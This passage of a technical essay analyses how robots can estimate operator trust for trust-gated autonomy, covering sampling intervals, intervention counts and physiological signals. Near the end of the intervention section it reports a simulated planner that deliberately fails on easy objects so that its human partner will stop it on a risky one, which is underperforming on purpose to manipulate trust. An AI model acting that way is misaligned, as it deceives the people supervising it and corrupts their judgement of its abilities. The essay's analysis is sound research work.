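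| 120 s | 0.6 | 2.2 | ±9.2 points |
| 300 s | 0.1 | 1.2 | ±17 points |

With a graded gate and K = 2, trust settles much faster when the robot asks every minute than when it asks every two minutes. Suppose trust starts at 70 and its equilibrium is 60. A robot that asks every minute gets reports of 58.2 and then 60.3, by which point trust has nearly settled. If it asks every two minutes, it gets 51.0, 68.0 and 52.8, and the swings take more than 12 minutes to halve. With five minutes between questions, the swings grow until the robot alternates between its highest and lowest levels of autonomy and trust moves between 43 and 77, exactly as with an on/off gate.

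Engineers often treat a held reading as a dead time of half the sampling interval. This works when the interval is short compared with the swings, but near the limit of stability it overestimates how long the interval can be. With K = 2, the longest stable interval is 132 seconds, which makes answers 66 seconds old on average, yet the same loop stays stable with a dead time of up to 145 seconds. With K = 4, the longest stable interval is 61 seconds and the longest stable dead time is 56 seconds. As a rough guide, the longest safe interval is about as long as the longest safe dead time, not twice as long as the half-interval approximation implies.

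An on/off gate produces a misleading record when the operator is asked for a trust rating every five minutes. The operator answers 77, then 43, then 77 again, and the robot changes mode after every answer. Each answer is accurate and each change of mode follows the rule, but anyone reading the log would conclude that the operator is indecisive. One clue to the real cause is that the switching follows the timing of the questions. With the threshold in the middle, a full cycle lasts exactly two intervals, so asking twice as often would halve its length. With the threshold at 50 and a question every minute, the robot repeatedly spends two minutes in full autonomy and then one in shared control.

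### Cycles that fall between the questions

Regular questions can also miss a cycle that has another cause. In the earlier on/off cycle with 30 seconds of dead time, trust swings 4.4 points either side of 60 every 108 seconds. If a researcher also asks the operator about trust every 108 seconds, every question falls at the same point in the cycle. Every answer is then 64.4 if the first question comes at the peak, or 55.6 if it comes at the trough. Trust appears constant, although it varies by almost nine points.

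Engineers call this aliasing, and it doesn't require such an exact match. If the researcher asks every 120 seconds, each question comes 12 seconds later in the cycle than the last, and the answers trace a slow wave that takes 18 minutes to repeat. That wave would be easy to mistake for a gradual change in trust, or for drift. To record the cycle properly, the researcher has to ask more than twice per cycle, which here means more often than every 54 seconds. Smoothing the answers afterwards does not help, because they contain no trace of the true timing. Asking at irregular times turns the false wave into scatter, which at least shows that trust is changing.

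Regular routes make such coincidences more likely. A patrol robot might circle a site every five minutes, crossing one bad stretch on each lap. If it also asks about trust every five minutes, it may always ask just after the bad stretch, or always just before it.

Brief failures are easy to miss too. In the simulator study's drives with early failures, the car swerved strongly twice, for about 20 seconds each time, a little over two minutes apart. Trust dropped after the first failure and was already rising again by 10 seconds after the second ended. A question every five minutes could have missed both failures. Ebinger and colleagues caught these changes because they timed their questions 10 and 90 seconds after events they had planned. Walker and colleagues recommend identifying in advance when trust is likely to change and planning measurements around those moments. A robot in the field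 can do this only for events it detects, such as a slipping wheel, and its sensors will miss some of the mistakes that reduce trust in it.

### What frequent questions do to the operator

Asking more often would solve most of these problems, but each question interrupts the operator. If an answer takes five seconds, a question every 30 seconds takes up a sixth of the operator's time. *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours* notes that stopping people to collect ratings is often too disruptive when they are working with an agent in real time. Williams and colleagues used a simulation that paused for answers, which can avoid some of the disruption, but a robot halfway down a slope usually can't pause.

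Questions may also change the trust they measure, which psychologists call reactivity. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* argues that people consciously examine their trust only when someone prompts them or something defies their expectations. If so, a prompt may produce a judgement the operator would not otherwise have made. A question just after a wheel slips could make the slip seem more important, and one during an uneventful period could remind the operator that nothing has gone wrong for a while. The paper warns that prompting people, or resetting the slider to the middle, would produce more ratings but alter their attention.

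Small effects could add up. If each question lowers trust by one point, and the loss fades at the same rate as other changes in trust, then trust is on average T/h points lower than it would be without questions. That is 0.4 points with a question every five minutes but 4 points with one every 30 seconds, enough to take an operator from 63 to 59 and change the robot's mode. Shortening the interval to stabilise the loop would therefore bias trust downwards. If questions raised trust instead, they would bias it upwards by the same amount.

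It is unclear whether questions have effects of this size, because experiments that vary only how often people are asked about trust are hard to find. The closest comparison may be between two wheelchair studies from the same laboratory. In *Building trust in assistive robotics* (Lingg and Demiris, 2023), 27 people also delivered packages with an autonomous wheelchair, but they answered trust questionnaires only before and after. Poor performance damaged attitudes to the wheelchair in that study, and good performance was associated with higher trust in the study with Trusty, where people reported their trust continuously. Continuous reporting therefore did not eliminate the effect of performance. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and a bias of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

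A direct experiment would be simple. Researchers could show everyone the same robot behaviour and ask one group about trust every 30 seconds, a second group every five minutes and a third only at the end. They could then compare the groups' final questionnaires and how often participants intervened. Until someone runs this experiment, the main argument against frequent questions is the time they take.

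Trust gating adds another kind of reactivity, because the operator's answer changes what the robot does. In the slider study, one participant reported having moved the slider to test whether it affected the robot. It would affect a trust-gated robot, and operators would probably discover this quickly. Those who wanted more control for an unrelated reason, such as boredom, could then get it by reporting low trust. They would be using the slider as a mode switch, which would make it a poorer measure of trust.

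### Letting the operator choose the moment

An optional slider avoids interruptions, but the robot gets a new trust rating only when the operator decides to use it. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics* examined those decisions in 65 people, with an average age of just under 20, who commanded a robot arm to sort coloured blocks in a simulated space station. Each person completed ten trials of four grasps. The screen showed which of two algorithms was controlling the arm. One always placed the blocks correctly, and the other was wrong half the time. The instructions invited people to adjust the slider throughout but did not require them to.

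They used it in 556 of 2,061 grasps, or 27%. A grasp lasted about 20 seconds, so there was roughly one rating per 75 seconds of robot work. Most ratings came during the last grasp of a trial, which left longer gaps elsewhere. If the ratings had been evenly spaced, a graded gate with K up to 3.3 would have been stable in the running example.

The researchers analysed what affected the timing of ratings with a survival model, which estimates how likely an event is at each moment, given that it has not happened yet. Once the arm had placed a block, a rating became about seven times as likely per second as before in the first three grasps of a trial, and about ten times as likely in the last. The person's level of trust had no measurable effect on the timing, and the success or failure of the grasp had little effect. People apparently rated when they could see the outcome and had time to respond.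 In the first three grasps, they had only about ten seconds before the arm picked up the next block.

This is a problem for a gate, because the timing of the reports depends on the task as well as on changes in trust. The model also covers only grasps in which people used the slider, so it explains when they rated within a grasp but not why they left the slider alone in the other 73%. Their trust may have been steady, or they may have been waiting for more evidence, as the researchers suggest.

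When people moved the slider, they often moved it a long way. The average change was a drop of 14.7 points with the unreliable algorithm and a rise of 16.3 points with the reliable one, with standard deviations over 30 points in both cases. In the running example, an operator who waits for a change of 30 points would not touch the slider until trust had moved through most of its 40-point range.

### Reporting only changes

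Event-triggered sampling makes this irregularity deliberate by sending a new value only when it differs enough from the last one. Williams and colleagues designed their study around this method. Before each session, participants filled in a 14-item questionnaire, which set the starting value of trust. During the mission, they pressed one of three buttons to report a five-point rise, a five-point fall or no change in their trust. The simulation also sent updates on the number of survivors found, and recorded changes to the width of the robots' formation, only when the changes were large enough.

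The researchers then fitted switched linear models to the reports. These use one linear equation while the robots are doing worse than their long-run average and another otherwise, which lets trust fall faster than it rises. Extra equations near the ends of the scale keep trust between 0 and 100. The researchers fitted the models to each participant's first full session and tested them on the second. The largest prediction error was highest for a single model of the whole group, lower for models of individuals, and lowest for models of two clusters of similar people. Williams and colleagues suggest that the individual models had fitted quirks of a single session. They hope such models will let a robot track trust with few reports, but left the closed loop to future work.

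In principle, event-triggered reports remove the gain limit on a graded gate. If the operator reports every five-point change immediately, the robot's stored value is never more than five points off, however old the last report is. A five-point error shifts the value that trust moves toward by 5K points, and feedback reduces the effect on trust by a factor of 1 + K. Trust therefore settles within 5K/(1 + K) points of its resting value, which is less than five points for any K.

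With an on/off gate, event-triggered sampling reduces the number of reports only when trust is steady. On hard ground, the example robot would switch to shared control when the operator reports 55 and back to full autonomy at 60. Trust would cycle between those values, with a report about every 31 seconds. A robot that asks at fixed intervals would need to ask every 30 seconds to keep the swing equally small, which is nearly the same rate. On easy ground, with trust steady at 80, the operator might report nothing for an hour, while asking every 30 seconds would require 120 answers.

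Unlike ratings on a fixed scale, reports of change accumulate errors. If an operator forgets to report a five-point drop, the estimate stays five points too high until something corrects it. If one report in five were wrong by five points, in either direction at random, the estimate would have a standard error of 10 points after 15 minutes of reports every 45 seconds. Occasionally asking the operator for their absolute level of trust would remove the accumulated error.

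The larger problem is that silence is ambiguous. It may mean that trust has not changed, or that the operator is too busy to report, has forgotten about the buttons or has left the desk. A robot that treats silence as unchanged trust may continue in full autonomy with an overloaded operator, while one that treats it as a loss of trust will hand work back to people who were content to let it drive.

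Operators are also most likely to stay silent when the robot is in trouble. When it starts to slip down a bank, the operator's trust falls, but they are watching the terrain and may not report the change until the trouble is over. This delay brings back dead time, and with it the risk of overshoot that event-triggered sampling was supposed to remove.

In the study by Williams and colleagues, the pause after 45 silent seconds and the "no change" button limited the ambiguity of silence. In the running example, a maximum gap of 45 seconds would keep a graded gate stable for any K below 5.4, even if reports came irregularly and the operator ignored every change until the pause. However, a calm operator would have to press a button every 45 seconds to confirm that nothing had changed. A robot could ask less often if it had another way to interpret silence, such as a model that predicts trust from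 the robot's own performance. The operator's use of the controls may also help, since someone who no longer trusts the robot on the bank will probably take over before reaching for a trust button.

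## Intervention rates: few events, and a measure that depends on the robot's mode

An operator who loses trust in a robot will often take the controls, press the stop button or cancel a planned move. These interventions are useful as evidence of trust because robots usually log them anyway, so there is no need to question the operator. They also relate directly to trust in the sense of willingness to let the robot act alone. However, they are so rare that measuring their rate takes a long time, and the rate can change with the robot's mode even when the operator's trust stays the same.

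### How long it takes to measure a rate

Suppose interventions come at random, at a steady average rate. If the expected number in some period is n, the actual count will typically differ from it by about √n, a relative error of 1/√n. Estimating the rate to within 20% therefore takes about 25 interventions. At one a minute, that requires a 25-minute window, and the resulting average reflects trust as it was about 12 minutes ago.

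Suppose that in the running example the operator intervenes (100 − trust)/40 times a minute under full autonomy on hard ground. The operator then intervenes once a minute when trust is 60 and once every two minutes when trust is 80. The table shows the typical error in the trust estimate when trust is 60.

| Counting window | Expected interventions | Relative error of the count | Error in the trust estimate | Average age of the evidence |
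|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 1 | 100% | 40 points | 30 s |
| 5 min | 5 | 45% | 18 points | 2.5 min |
| 10 min | 10 | 32% | 13 points | 5 min |
| 25 min | 25 | 20% | 8 points | 12.5 min |
| 100 min | 100 | 10% | 4 points | 50 min |

With the 25-minute window, the estimate is about as precise as a single spoken rating, which takes a few seconds. The window also responds slowly to changes in trust. Six minutes of full autonomy lower trust from 80 to 42, but 19 of the 25 minutes in the window are then still from before the fall. A short window may contain no interventions. While trust falls from 80 to 60, the operator intervenes about once on average, and in about a third of cases not at all.

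Real interventions probably cluster, because one bad stretch of ground can prompt several takeovers in a row. If they come in threes, 25 interventions amount to only about eight independent events, and the error rises from 20% to about 35%.

Interventions may also be less frequent than one a minute. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. The robot either tried to collect an object by itself or asked the supervisor to do it by remote control. Participants interrupted 18.5% of the robot's own attempts when obstacles were in the way and 0.6% when the object was easy to reach. Given the mix of objects, that comes to about four interventions per person in a session of about an hour. At that rate, 25 interventions would take more than six hours.

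### When a change of mode looks like a change in trust

The operator can intervene only while the robot is acting. If the robot does less by itself, the operator has fewer actions to stop, so the number of interventions falls regardless of how trust changes.

Suppose the operator's trust stays at 50 in either mode, so that shared control is always correct. Under full autonomy, the operator intervenes 1.25 times a minute. In shared control, the robot drives alone a quarter of the time, and the operator intervenes a quarter as often, about 0.31 times a minute. An estimator that uses the full-autonomy rule in both modes converts this lower rate into a trust estimate of about 88. The robot therefore switches to full autonomy, and the operator again intervenes 1.25 times a minute. The estimate then returns to 50, and the robot goes back to shared control.

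If the software restarts its count every ten minutes, the robot changes mode about every ten minutes while the operator's trust stays below 60. Chance variation in the counts makes the timing uneven, and about 30% of the ten-minute periods in full autonomy are followed by another. To anyone who looks only at the estimates, trust will appear to swing between 50 and 88.

Unlike the earlier cycles, this one can occur even if autonomy does not affect trust, because the robot's mode affects the measurement directly. Neither prompt readings nor a low loop gain can prevent it. The bias is also severe, since in shared control even an operator with zero trust would appear to have a trust of 75.

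The software can instead underestimate trust if it counts every steering correction in shared control as an override. An operator who corrects the steering three times a minute as a normal part of sharing the driving would appear to have no trust, and the robot would never return to full autonomy.

A robot that acts only on orders receives no interventions. The estimator must then either treat the lack of interventions as trust, which is unsafe, or keep its last estimate, in which case a distrusted robot may never get the chance to show that it can be trusted. The grocery-shelf study has a mild version of this problem. When the robot asked for help, participants always took over, whether their trust was high or low, so their response carried no information about trust.

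### What an intervention can mean

Interventions are an ambiguous sign of trust even when the robot's mode stays the same. Mangalindan and colleagues fitted a model in which a supervisor's trust is either high or low, and estimated how often supervisors in each state interrupt an autonomous attempt.

| Supervisor's trust | Interrupts on easy objects | Interrupts on hard objects |
|---|---|---|
| High | about 0% | 6% |
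| Low | 3% | 57% |

On these figures, a trusting supervisor interrupts twice as often with difficult objects as a distrustful one does with easy objects. A robot that moves from easy to difficult ground will therefore receive more interventions even if its operator's trust doesn't change.

Operators may also intervene because they want something done differently, such as taking another route or visiting a particular building first, without doubting the robot's driving. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with AI coding agents, illustrates this in a different setting. Of its respondents, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, mostly because the agent had departed from the intent, scope or direction of the task. Such departures may reduce trust, but a developer can correct them without thinking the agent incompetent.

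*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) found that projects accepted another coding agent's changes more often when a person had intervened. One plausible reason is that people bother to correct work they intend to keep, so intervening may even be a sign that they value it.

A lack of interventions is also hard to interpret, because the operator may not have been watching. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) separates the decision to monitor a robot from the decision to stop it, and assumes that both become less likely as trust rises. But an operator may also look away because of a phone call or a second robot, and in that case the lack of interventions doesn't indicate trust.

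The largest data sets on how supervision changes with experience come from coding agents, and they show that people can both grant more autonomy and interrupt more. Users of Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, can approve its actions one by one or let it proceed without asking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users let it proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to about 9% of work steps.

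Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Users who approve every action can object before it happens, but once they let the agent run, they have to interrupt it to object. An estimator that counted interruptions as distrust would produce lower trust estimates for the experienced users, although they had given the agent more freedom. People who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start, which weakens the comparison.

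Other figures for the same agent show different trends. Anthropic reports that interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that interruptions in logs from open-source developers were stable over time. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and the rate was similar whether the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code or none of it.

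The rate also depends heavily on what counts as an intervention. In the logs that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, but they objected in about half of all turns if corrections and complaints made after the agent had finished also count. Collecting 25 events would take more than 500 turns with the narrow definition and about 50 with the broad one, though many of the events counted under the broad definition may be ordinary steps in working out what the user wants.

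Approvals are not a reliable sign of trust either. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of permission requests, and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. From 14 August 2026, an automatic classifier screens actions by default in new sessions on several plans, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). Users therefore see fewer requests, and comparing approval rates before and after that date would not separate any change in trust from the change of mode.

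### Inferring trust from single decisions

A robot can use fewer than 25 interventions if it can account for how much each one reveals about trust. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* applies this approach to the table-clearing task with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard method for planning when part of the situation is hidden. Here, the hidden part is the partner's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7.

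The table held three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reached for an object, the partner could stop it and move the object by hand, or leave the robot alone. The team earned 1 point if the robot moved a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team lost no points if the robot dropped a bottle, 4 if it dropped the can and 9 if it broke the glass. If the partner intervened, the team scored zero for that object.

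To learn how people behave, the researchers collected usable data from 222 people online, who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to intervene, and rated their trust after each object. The fitted model says that a person leaves the robot alone with probability

S(b · gain − (1 − b) · loss)

where b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, which rises with trust, and S is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. A partner who gave the robot a 70% chance with every object would stop it 33% of the time for a bottle, 45% for the can and 65% for the glass. The same belief thus produces very different intervention rates, depending on what is at stake.

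Including trust improved the model's predictions only slightly. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit, was −153.4 with trust and −156.4 without it, and the version with trust has more adjustable parameters. The observed intervention rate for the glass dropped clearly only at the highest level of trust, so interventions may be a poor measure of differences between lower levels.

During the task, the robot keeps a probability for each of the seven trust levels. If the partner stops it from taking the glass, it raises the probability of low levels. It then adjusts the probabilities for the effect of the event itself on trust. In the data, trust rose after a success, fell after a failure, and stayed level or fell slightly after an intervention. An intervention therefore also prevents a success that might have raised trust.

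Two experiments compared this robot, which left the glass until last, with one that ignored trust and started with the glass. One was online with 201 people, and the other was in the laboratory with 20 people and a real robot. The robot always succeeded unless someone stopped it. The robot that tracked trust earned more in both experiments, with a medium effect online and a very large one in the laboratory. Online, people intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass when the robot tracked trust. In the laboratory, they never intervened on the can and intervened 71% less often on the glass.

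Participants' reported trust nevertheless followed a similar course in both groups. The robot that accounted for trust did better mainly by taking risks later, after several successes had raised trust. The researchers suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones, which may have made up for the extra interventions in the group whose robot ignored trust. Inferring trust from total interventions would have given a large difference between the groups, which the questionnaires did not show.

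These experiments say little about oscillation. Each session had only five decisions, and a robot that always succeeds creates a positive loop.

The robot in the grocery-shelf study comes closer to an on/off gate. It always tries easy objects by itself, but it tries a hard one only when it estimates the probability of high trust to be above 0.73. Otherwise it asks for help. Its update rule treats an intervention as a bad experience that may have lowered trust. With the fitted values, a single intervention on a hard object lowers the probability from its starting value of 0.82 to 0.57, which is enough to switch the robot to asking for help with hard objects.

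Once the robot has stopped trying hard objects, it starts again regardless of what the supervisor does. In the fitted model, asking for help with a hard object turns low trust into high trust 13% of the time, perhaps because the robot appears careful. After four such requests, the robot's trust estimate passes 0.73 and it goes back to trying hard objects, although it has learned nothing new about this supervisor. The paper reports an uncertainty of 17 percentage points for the 13% figure, so the true value could be zero. If the model used zero, the robot would never try a hard object again.

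The policy still worked well in the researchers' test. For the 18 people whose data they analysed, the median score was 84 with this robot and 69 with one that never asked for help. Trust, measured by questionnaire, was also higher after working with this robot (50.7 against 44.9). But the comparison does not separate the benefit of tracking trust from the benefit of asking for help. By the paper's figures, a robot that asked for help with every hard object, regardless of trust, would score about 76.

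Participants' own ratings give the trust estimates some independent support. In the study's first experiment, with 33 people, the model's probability of high trust generally rose with those ratings. But the probability varied widely at middling ratings, and nobody chose any of the three lowest, so the model remains untested at the low levels of trust that a gate would most need to detect.

### Correcting for mode, difficulty and silence

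The simplest fix is to divide the number of interventions by the time the robot spends acting alone. In the ten-minute example, this changes the shared-control rate from 0.31 interventions per minute to 1.25 per minute of autonomous driving, so the estimate stays at 50 in both modes and the false cycle disappears. Interventions are still scarce, however. Collecting 25 of them takes 20 minutes under full autonomy and 80 minutes in shared control, so estimating trust takes longest for the operators who trust the robot least.

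Minutes of autonomous driving also differ in how much evidence of trust they provide. In shared control the operator steers past the worst places, so the robot drives on easier ground and there are fewer reasons to stop it. The robot can correct for this by comparing each of the operator's decisions with what a trusting operator and a distrustful one would probably do in the same situation. At the interruption rates for the grocery shelves, one hard object that the supervisor leaves to the robot is as strong a sign of trust as about 26 easy ones.

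This correction works only if the robot recognises difficulty. If its sensors miss a soft patch of ground and the operator takes over in time, the robot will mistake a sensible response to danger for distrust on easy terrain. Differences between people cause similar errors, and the table-clearing researchers acknowledge that using one behavioural model for everyone is a limitation. A cautious person who intervenes often will seem distrustful unless the robot accounts for that person's usual rate. Other evidence can help. The OPTIMo estimator, for example, combines interventions with the robot's performance and the operator's own feedback.

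Neither correction helps when the robot does nothing the operator could stop. The robot can then probe by occasionally acting alone to see whether the operator allows it. If the supervisor let the grocery-shelf robot handle a single hard object alone, that would be enough to raise its trust estimate from 0.57 past the threshold of 0.73. However, attempts at hard objects failed a quarter of the time, and a failure could lower trust.

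The table-clearing model also produced probing in a simulation where the robot was likely to drop the glass. The robot reached for the can first to find out how much its partner trusted it. If the partner let it continue, the robot inferred that trust was too high and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the partner would stop it from taking the glass. This policy scored slightly better on average than one that maximised trust (−1.33 against −1.67). Few operators would want a robot to fail on purpose, but reaching for a moderately risky object first is a reasonable way to learn about trust.

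On the hard ground of the running example, a probe has to be short because full autonomy itself lowers trust, from 80 to 64 in one minute. But one minute is too short for a useful count of interventions. An operator whose trust stayed at 80 would have a 61% chance of not intervening in that time, and one whose trust stayed at 50 would have a 29% chance. A ten-minute probe would give a clearer count, but it would lower trust almost to 40. A single difficult manoeuvre is therefore a better probe than a longer spell of ordinary driving, because a distrustful operator would very probably stop it.

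## Gaze and physiological signals: fast sensors, long windows

Sensors can record signals from an operator's eyes, skin, heart and brain many times a second, with no need to question the operator or wait for them to intervene. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022) proposes using such signals to track drivers' trust as it changes. A single reading provides almost no evidence of trust, so software has to summarise many readings over a window of time, and this window usually causes far more delay than the sensor. The signals also respond to workload, stress and movement, all of which can change when the robot changes mode.

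### From an event to a trust estimate

Green and Iqbal (2025), in *Using Physiological Measures, Gaze, and Facial Expressions to Model Human Trust*, asked 30 people to watch a robot arm make four sandwiches and report its mistakes while they solved word searches. Special glasses recorded their gaze 200 times a second. A wristband recorded their pulse 64 times a second, and their skin temperature and skin conductance (which rises with sweating) four times a second. The researchers reduced each signal to its mean and standard deviation over 30-second windows, starting a new one every 10 seconds.

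Suppose the robot misplaces an ingredient and the observer's trust falls. The observer may look up within a second, and the glasses register the movement within 5 milliseconds. But for the first 15 seconds, most of the data in the window come from before the mistake. Each result stays in use until the next one arrives 10 seconds later, so the data behind the estimate are on average 20 seconds old. The window accounts for 15 of those seconds, which is 3,000 times the gap between gaze samples.

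Some gaze measures need even longer windows. If an operator glances at the robot six times a minute, a 30-second window contains about three glances. Estimating the glance rate to within 20% requires about 25 glances, the same number as for interventions, and collecting them takes a little over four minutes.

Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes, allows much shorter windows. Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, recorded EEG 256 times a second and skin conductance 52 times a second, and cut both into one-second windows that overlapped by half. The classifier's output fluctuated, so they replaced each value with the median of 15 values. In continuous use, such a median would respond to a sudden change only after eight new values, or about four seconds, although R&D World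 described the method as working "in real time, or without delay".

Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, takes longer to measure because each heartbeat adds only one interval. If the intervals vary independently, estimating their standard deviation to within 10% takes about 50 beats, or 46 seconds at 65 beats a minute. Real heart rates rise and fall over several beats, so the window probably has to be longer.

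Alzahrani's (2025) thesis, *Measuring Human's Trust in Robots in Real-time During Human-Robot Interaction*, used the longest windows. People played a bluffing card game either against a small humanoid robot or cooperatively, with its advice. Alzahrani averaged heart rate and other signals over each decision, then over all similar decisions in a session. Sessions of the cooperative game lasted about seven and a half minutes.

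The table combines figures from these three studies. The response times are rules of thumb, and the heart-rate variability window is the estimate above.

| Signal | Body's response | Time between samples | Window for one feature | Cleaning and classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze position | Under 1 s | 5 ms | 30 s | Little delay once the classifier is trained |
| Skin conductance | 1–3 s | 19 to 250 ms | 1 to 30 s | Smoothing over 8 samples, about 0.15 s |
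| Heart rate | A few seconds | One beat, about 0.9 s | One decision, then a whole session | Noise filter, about 0.1 s |
| Heart-rate variability | A few seconds | One beat, about 0.9 s | At least 46 s | Removal of false beats |
| EEG | Under 1 s | 4 ms | 1 s | Median of 15 outputs, about 4 s |

The pupil's response can also add a noticeable delay. *Modelling the Trust Value for Human Agents Based on Real-Time Human States* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) infers attention from pupil size with a formula in which the response to a brief event peaks after five seconds. That figure is a model setting, not a measurement from participants. It is still only a third of the average delay from a 30-second window.

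A total delay of 20 seconds is short compared with the two-minute time constant of trust in the running example. A graded gate with a loop gain of 2 or 4 tolerates it easily, but one with a gain of 20 does not. With an on/off gate on hard ground, trust would swing about three points either side of 60, and a full cycle would take about 74 seconds. Bodily signals can therefore be quick enough for most gates, though it is less clear that they measure trust.

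### What counts as noise

Some of the noise is random variation, which averaging reduces. Movement causes larger errors. Akash and colleagues asked people to keep their hands still on the desk, and left out two EEG channels because eye movements and blinks had contaminated them. They also excluded three of their 48 participants because their brain recordings looked abnormal. An operator who steers a robot with a joystick cannot keep both hands still, and a system used in the field has to work even for operators whose recordings look abnormal.

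A brief artefact can distort the reading for a whole window. Lin and colleagues calculate a stress index that is inversely proportional to the difference between the longest and shortest heartbeat intervals. Suppose the intervals range from 820 to 1,020 milliseconds, and the sensor then misses one beat. Two intervals merge into one of about 1,840 milliseconds, the range grows from 200 to 1,020 milliseconds, and the index drops to about a fifth of its value. The operator appears much calmer until the false interval leaves the window.

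People also differ in how their bodies respond. When Akash and colleagues selected the most informative measures for each person separately, only 11 of the 149 candidates were useful for at least four of the 45 participants. Green and Iqbal recorded everyone at rest for four minutes and subtracted each person's resting averages from their later physiological readings. This removes differences in resting level, but a person whose skin conductance reacts twice as strongly as another's will still seem to have larger changes in trust.

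The most serious errors come from real bodily responses to something other than trust. Skin conductance rises with stress and mental effort as well as with distrust. Luo, Weng and colleagues estimate an operator's workload from eye-tracking data in *Real-time Workload Estimation Using Eye Tracking*, so a trust estimator that uses the same kind of data may partly be measuring workload. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* warns more generally that a measure may capture a different aspect of trust from the one researchers intended.

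Workload can reverse the usual interpretation of gaze. Sato (2020), in *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, describes earlier experiments in which people with a harder main task looked at the automation less and also trusted it less. Many researchers take frequent monitoring as a sign of distrust, so an estimator based on this assumption would raise its trust estimate just as trust was falling.

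### When the robot's mode changes the signal

As with intervention counts, a confound that changes with the robot's mode becomes part of the feedback loop. Suppose the robot in the running example estimates trust from how much the operator watches it. This might work under full autonomy, when a trusting operator can attend to something else. But under shared control, the operator has to watch the robot to steer it, however much they trust it. If this makes the estimate 25 points too low, the estimate never rises above 55 on hard ground, even when trust approaches 80, so the robot stays in shared control.

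With an error of only 10 points, the robot would return to full autonomy when true trust reached 70 but still leave it when trust fell to 60. The confound would act like the hysteresis described earlier, slowing the cycle and widening the swing in trust.

An error in the other direction makes the robot switch more often. Some operators may find watching a robot slide about more stressful than steering it. Suppose this stress raises skin conductance and makes the estimate 10 points too low under full autonomy, but not under shared control. If the operator's trust stays at 65, the estimate under full autonomy is 55, so the robot switches to shared control. There the estimate returns to 65, and the robot switches back. With a 30-second window and an update every 10 seconds, the robot changes mode every 20 seconds for as long as this lasts.

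More averaging cannot remove this error, because it stays constant while the robot remains in one mode. Doubling the window to 60 seconds lengthens the cycle from 40 to 70 seconds, but the robot keeps switching modes even though trust has not changed.

Workload can produce a similar cycle. An overloaded operator looks away from the robot, the estimator wrongly registers this as higher trust, and the robot switches to full autonomy. With less to do, the operator has time to watch the robot again, so the estimate falls and the robot hands back some of the work that caused the overload.

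Alzahrani's card games suggest how large such effects might be. Players blinked about 1.5 times per decision when they competed against the robot and almost nine times when they cooperated with it. Within each game, trusting and distrusting decisions differed by no more than 0.3 blinks on average. Cooperating players discussed their choices with the robot, so longer decisions may explain much of the gap, but an estimator trained on one game would still give wrong trust estimates in the other.

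A designer can reduce the problem by calibrating the estimator separately in each mode, using the operator's trust ratings as a reference. Windows that span a change of mode mix signals from both modes, so they need separate treatment. If the robot discards them, it has no fresh estimate for the first 30 seconds after each change. In the 74-second cycle above, the robot changes mode about every 37 seconds, so it would have fresh estimates for only about 7 seconds between changes.

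### How far to believe the reported accuracies

Published accuracies for trust classifiers range from barely better than chance to almost perfect. For a robot with a new operator, the relevant accuracy is the one measured during robot use, on people who were not in the training data. It also matters where the trust and distrust labels in the training data came from.

In a study by Akash and colleagues, people in a simulated car received reports from an obstacle detector and chose whether to trust each one. The detector was always right in one block of trials and right only half the time in another. The researchers labelled all data from the reliable block as trust and all data from the faulty block as distrust, rather than asking participants how much they trusted the detector. A separate online study with 581 people supported this choice, because on average participants trusted the detector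 in reliable trials and distrusted it in faulty ones. But the labels could be wrong for any one person, particularly just after the detector's reliability changed, and one participant took five trials to adjust.

Mean accuracy was 71% when the classifiers used the same 12 measures for everyone and 79% when each used measures selected for one person. The researchers chose the shared measures using data from 33 people, then tested them on 12 others and got 73% accuracy. But they trained a separate classifier on each of those 12 people's own data, so a new operator would have to provide examples of trust and distrust before the system could work.

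Each person's trust and distrust data came from different blocks of the session, so a classifier could separate the two by detecting fatigue or slow sensor drift. Reversing the block order for some participants balanced such effects across the group, but not within one person's data. Slow changes in bodily signals can be substantial. In Alzahrani's cooperative game, average skin temperature was about 1.1 °C higher after the first session, whether or not people followed the robot's advice.

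Green and Iqbal report the highest accuracy. Their best classifier identified trust on a five-point scale 97.5% of the time from gaze, pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature. Participants filled in a trust survey after each four-minute task, and the researchers used that rating to label every window in the task. About 2,600 overlapping windows therefore share only 120 ratings.

The researchers tested the classifiers with ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. They don't report keeping each person's data in the same part. If they divided the windows at random, about 99% of the test windows had an adjacent window in the training data that had the same label and shared two-thirds of the same recording. The classifier could then score well by recognising the person and the task.

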